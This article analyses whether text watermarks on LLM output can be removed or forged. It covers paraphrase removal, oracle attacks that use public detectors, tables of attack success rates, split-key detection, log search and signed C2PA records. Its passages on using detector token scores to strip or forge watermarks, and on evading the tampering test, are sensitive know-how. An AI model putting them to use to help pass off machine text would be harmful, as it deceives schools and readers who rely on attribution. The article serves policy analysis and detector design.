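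Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) looked at Meyer's tool while choosing attacks to test in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*. They considered its character cleaning unnecessary and its rewriting equivalent to paraphrasing with a commercial language model. The later version of the tool therefore probably removes many watermarks. But several commercial models now add their own watermarks, so the rewritten text may carry a different company's watermark.

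Without a public detector, users could not check any of these claims. A student who trusted a tool that only deleted hidden characters would have handed in an essay with the watermark intact. For now, this uncertainty helps the provider, because even people who try to remove the watermark may fail without knowing it.

Some people who want to remove watermarks do not want to deceive anyone. Meyer told Business Insider that he supports attributing content but objects that a watermark "treats authorship as a binary thing", because it marks text that Claude edited as well as text that Claude wrote. Evidence that a student used a removal tool would therefore not prove that a model wrote the essay.

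The code does little about such tools. It bars signatories from selling or promoting them, but independent developers have not signed it. It also requires signatories to forbid users from removing marks, but only marks in metadata, so a provider can comply without prohibiting the removal of a text watermark.

### How a public detector would help an attacker

Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, argues that even a relatively weak unmarked model can remove SynthID-Text by paraphrasing, and that a free public detector would let people keep changing a text until it passed. Goedecke also expects the interoperability requirement to force providers to publish their methods, which would make removal even easier.

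Most of the experiments support the point about paraphrase, but "always" is too strong, because the best attack on k-SwordStamp succeeded on only about one text in ten. The other two points depend on how providers comply. Providers can keep the text detector from the public for now. They can also meet the interoperability requirement, which takes effect on 2 February 2027, without sharing their keys, by letting outside software query their detectors.

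Milis and colleagues compared attackers with different levels of access to find out how much a public detector would help them. An open model answered 1,000 questions, using about 360 tokens per answer on average. The detector had a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. In the forgery tests, the attackers tried to plant the watermark in human-written answers. The table shows how often the attackers succeeded against two single-key watermarks.

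| Attack | Watermark | No detector | Yes-or-no detector | Detector that scores each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rewriting | Aaronson's scheme | 70% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Removal by rewriting | Green list | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Removal by changing 10% of the text | Aaronson's scheme | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72% |
| Removal by changing 10% of the text | Green list | 9% | 11% | 16% |
| Forgery by rewriting | Aaronson's scheme | 0% | 0.6% | 21% |
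| Forgery by rewriting | Green list | 0.4% | 1.1% | 79% |

A yes-or-no answer from the detector helps only a little with removal, mainly because plain rewriting already works so well. Its main use is to show the attacker when to stop rewriting, which keeps the final text slightly closer to the original. It gives almost no help with forgery. Token scores are far more dangerous because they show the attacker which words to change and in which direction.

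A detector that reports one precise score for the whole text is nearly as risky, because an attacker can delete a token and see how much the score changes. The code allows providers to report what proportion of a text is machine-written and where those parts are. For plain text, this detail could give attackers some of the same help, so a provider would be wise to keep it from the public.

Milis and colleagues scored quality automatically by similarity to the original, so their removal rates include rewrites that a reader might reject. Comparing the rates across levels of access is more informative than any single rate.

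The oracle attack doesn't need a detector, but an attacker who could get yes-or-no answers from one would know when to stop. This would raise the removal rate and avoid needless damage to the text. Checking every version would mean submitting the same passage dozens or hundreds of times with small differences, a pattern providers could watch for.

The code makes this harder. It requires providers to delete each submitted text immediately after checking it and lets them keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security. Providers can still limit how many queries an ordinary user makes, but they must allow unlimited free use by schools, researchers and the media. Much would then depend on how well a university controlled its own account.

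### Publishing half of the watermark

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise that uses two keys. For each token, the software randomly picks one of the keys to guide the choice. The provider releases a detector for the public key and keeps the private key secret. An attacker who uses the public detector can see only half of the watermark, and changes aimed at that half leave the two halves out of balance.

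The provider measures this imbalance as

T = Σ (s_pub,t − s_priv,t)

where s_pub,t and s_priv,t are the scores of token t under the public and private keys. In an untouched text, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The provider flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often chance produces an imbalance as large as the real one. If it rarely does, someone has probably tampered with the text. A strongly negative T suggests removal and a strongly positive one suggests forgery.

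The tampering test catches most attackers who push the public score as far as they can, but a careful attacker can often avoid it by holding back. When the public detector showed token scores, the best careful rewriting attack removed the watermark without triggering the test 98.7% of the time, compared with 80.7% for plain rewriting without a detector. The best careful forgery passed both of the provider's tests 44.7% of the time. Splitting the key therefore doesn't make it safe to publish token scores. With a yes-or-no detector, careful removal did about as well as plain rewriting.

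Splitting the watermark between two keys also weakens it. The earlier green-list passage had 140 green tokens out of 200, for a z-score of 5.66. If each key guides half of the tokens, the public detector finds only about 120 green ones, because the tokens that follow the private key are green only by chance. The z-score falls to 2.83, and the passage would have to be four times as long to reach 5.66. Even the provider, combining both keys, gets only about 4. The experiments are consistent with this calculation: plain rewriting, done without any detector, removed 82% of the two-key version of Aaronson's watermark and 70% of the single-key version.

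### Searching the provider's logs

A provider can also search its past answers to check where a text came from, without relying on a watermark. The code permits this as an optional addition to watermarking. An exact search would miss a text after a few edits, so the provider would search by meaning. It would store an embedding of each answer and look for the one closest to the embedding of the suspect text.

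Matching a text against an archive of stored answers should work on many stripped texts, because removing a watermark usually changes the wording more than the content. But a large archive makes false matches likely. With a billion stored answers, keeping the overall false positive rate at 1% could require a false match rate of only 1 in 100 billion per answer. Students who answer the same question from the same textbook may write essays similar enough to count as a match even at that threshold. An essay would also be harder to match if the attacker let the oracle attack change its argument.

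Logs also make it harder to tell whether a model wrote a text or only edited it. If a student asks Claude to correct the spelling in an essay, the watermark may be too weak to detect, but the stored answer will match the essay almost word for word. The student's original request would show that they asked only for spelling corrections, but the code limits logging to outputs and explicitly creates no general commitment to keep prompts.

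The log would seriously threaten privacy even if it left out users' prompts. The provider would have to keep an archive of private letters, medical questions and unpublished work, and anyone allowed to search it could learn whether somebody had generated a similar text. An employer could submit a leaked complaint to find out whether its author had used the chatbot. To reduce these risks, Bontcheva and colleagues require providers to limit how long they keep logs and to give users control over what they store. These safeguards also reduce coverage, because a student who plans to cheat can use those controls to avoid leaving a record. Text from other companies' models, or from an open model on the student's own computer, never enters the log.

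Goedecke considers a method that needs no storage, in which the provider runs the suspect text through its models to see how closely their predictions match each word. Goedecke rejects it because too much human writing would resemble the model's and running every model on every query would cost too much.

### Signed records

A signed record is much more reliable when it is present. The provider hashes a file's contents and signs the result with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the contents have changed. A valid signature is almost impossible to forge without the private key. Publishing the checker does not help forgers, which is why Anthropic can give everyone a tool for checking files while keeping its text detector restricted.

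Signed records, however, do not help once text has been separated from its file. Anthropic attaches them to files under C2PA, an open standard that camera manufacturers also use, but someone who copies the words out of a document leaves the record behind, with no need for an oracle attack. Taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format can also remove the record.

The loss of privacy can be small. Anthropic's records show only that Claude helped make or process the file and don't identify the user. The code encourages providers to add the company's name, the AI system and the time of creation, but to keep private information out.

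Signed records could do more for people who want to prove they wrote something themselves. A word processor could sign and date successive drafts. This would help an honest student even if every watermark were removable, but it would reveal the student's working habits and cover only people who used the software from the start. A student could also cheat by slowly typing out a chatbot's answer with a few false starts.
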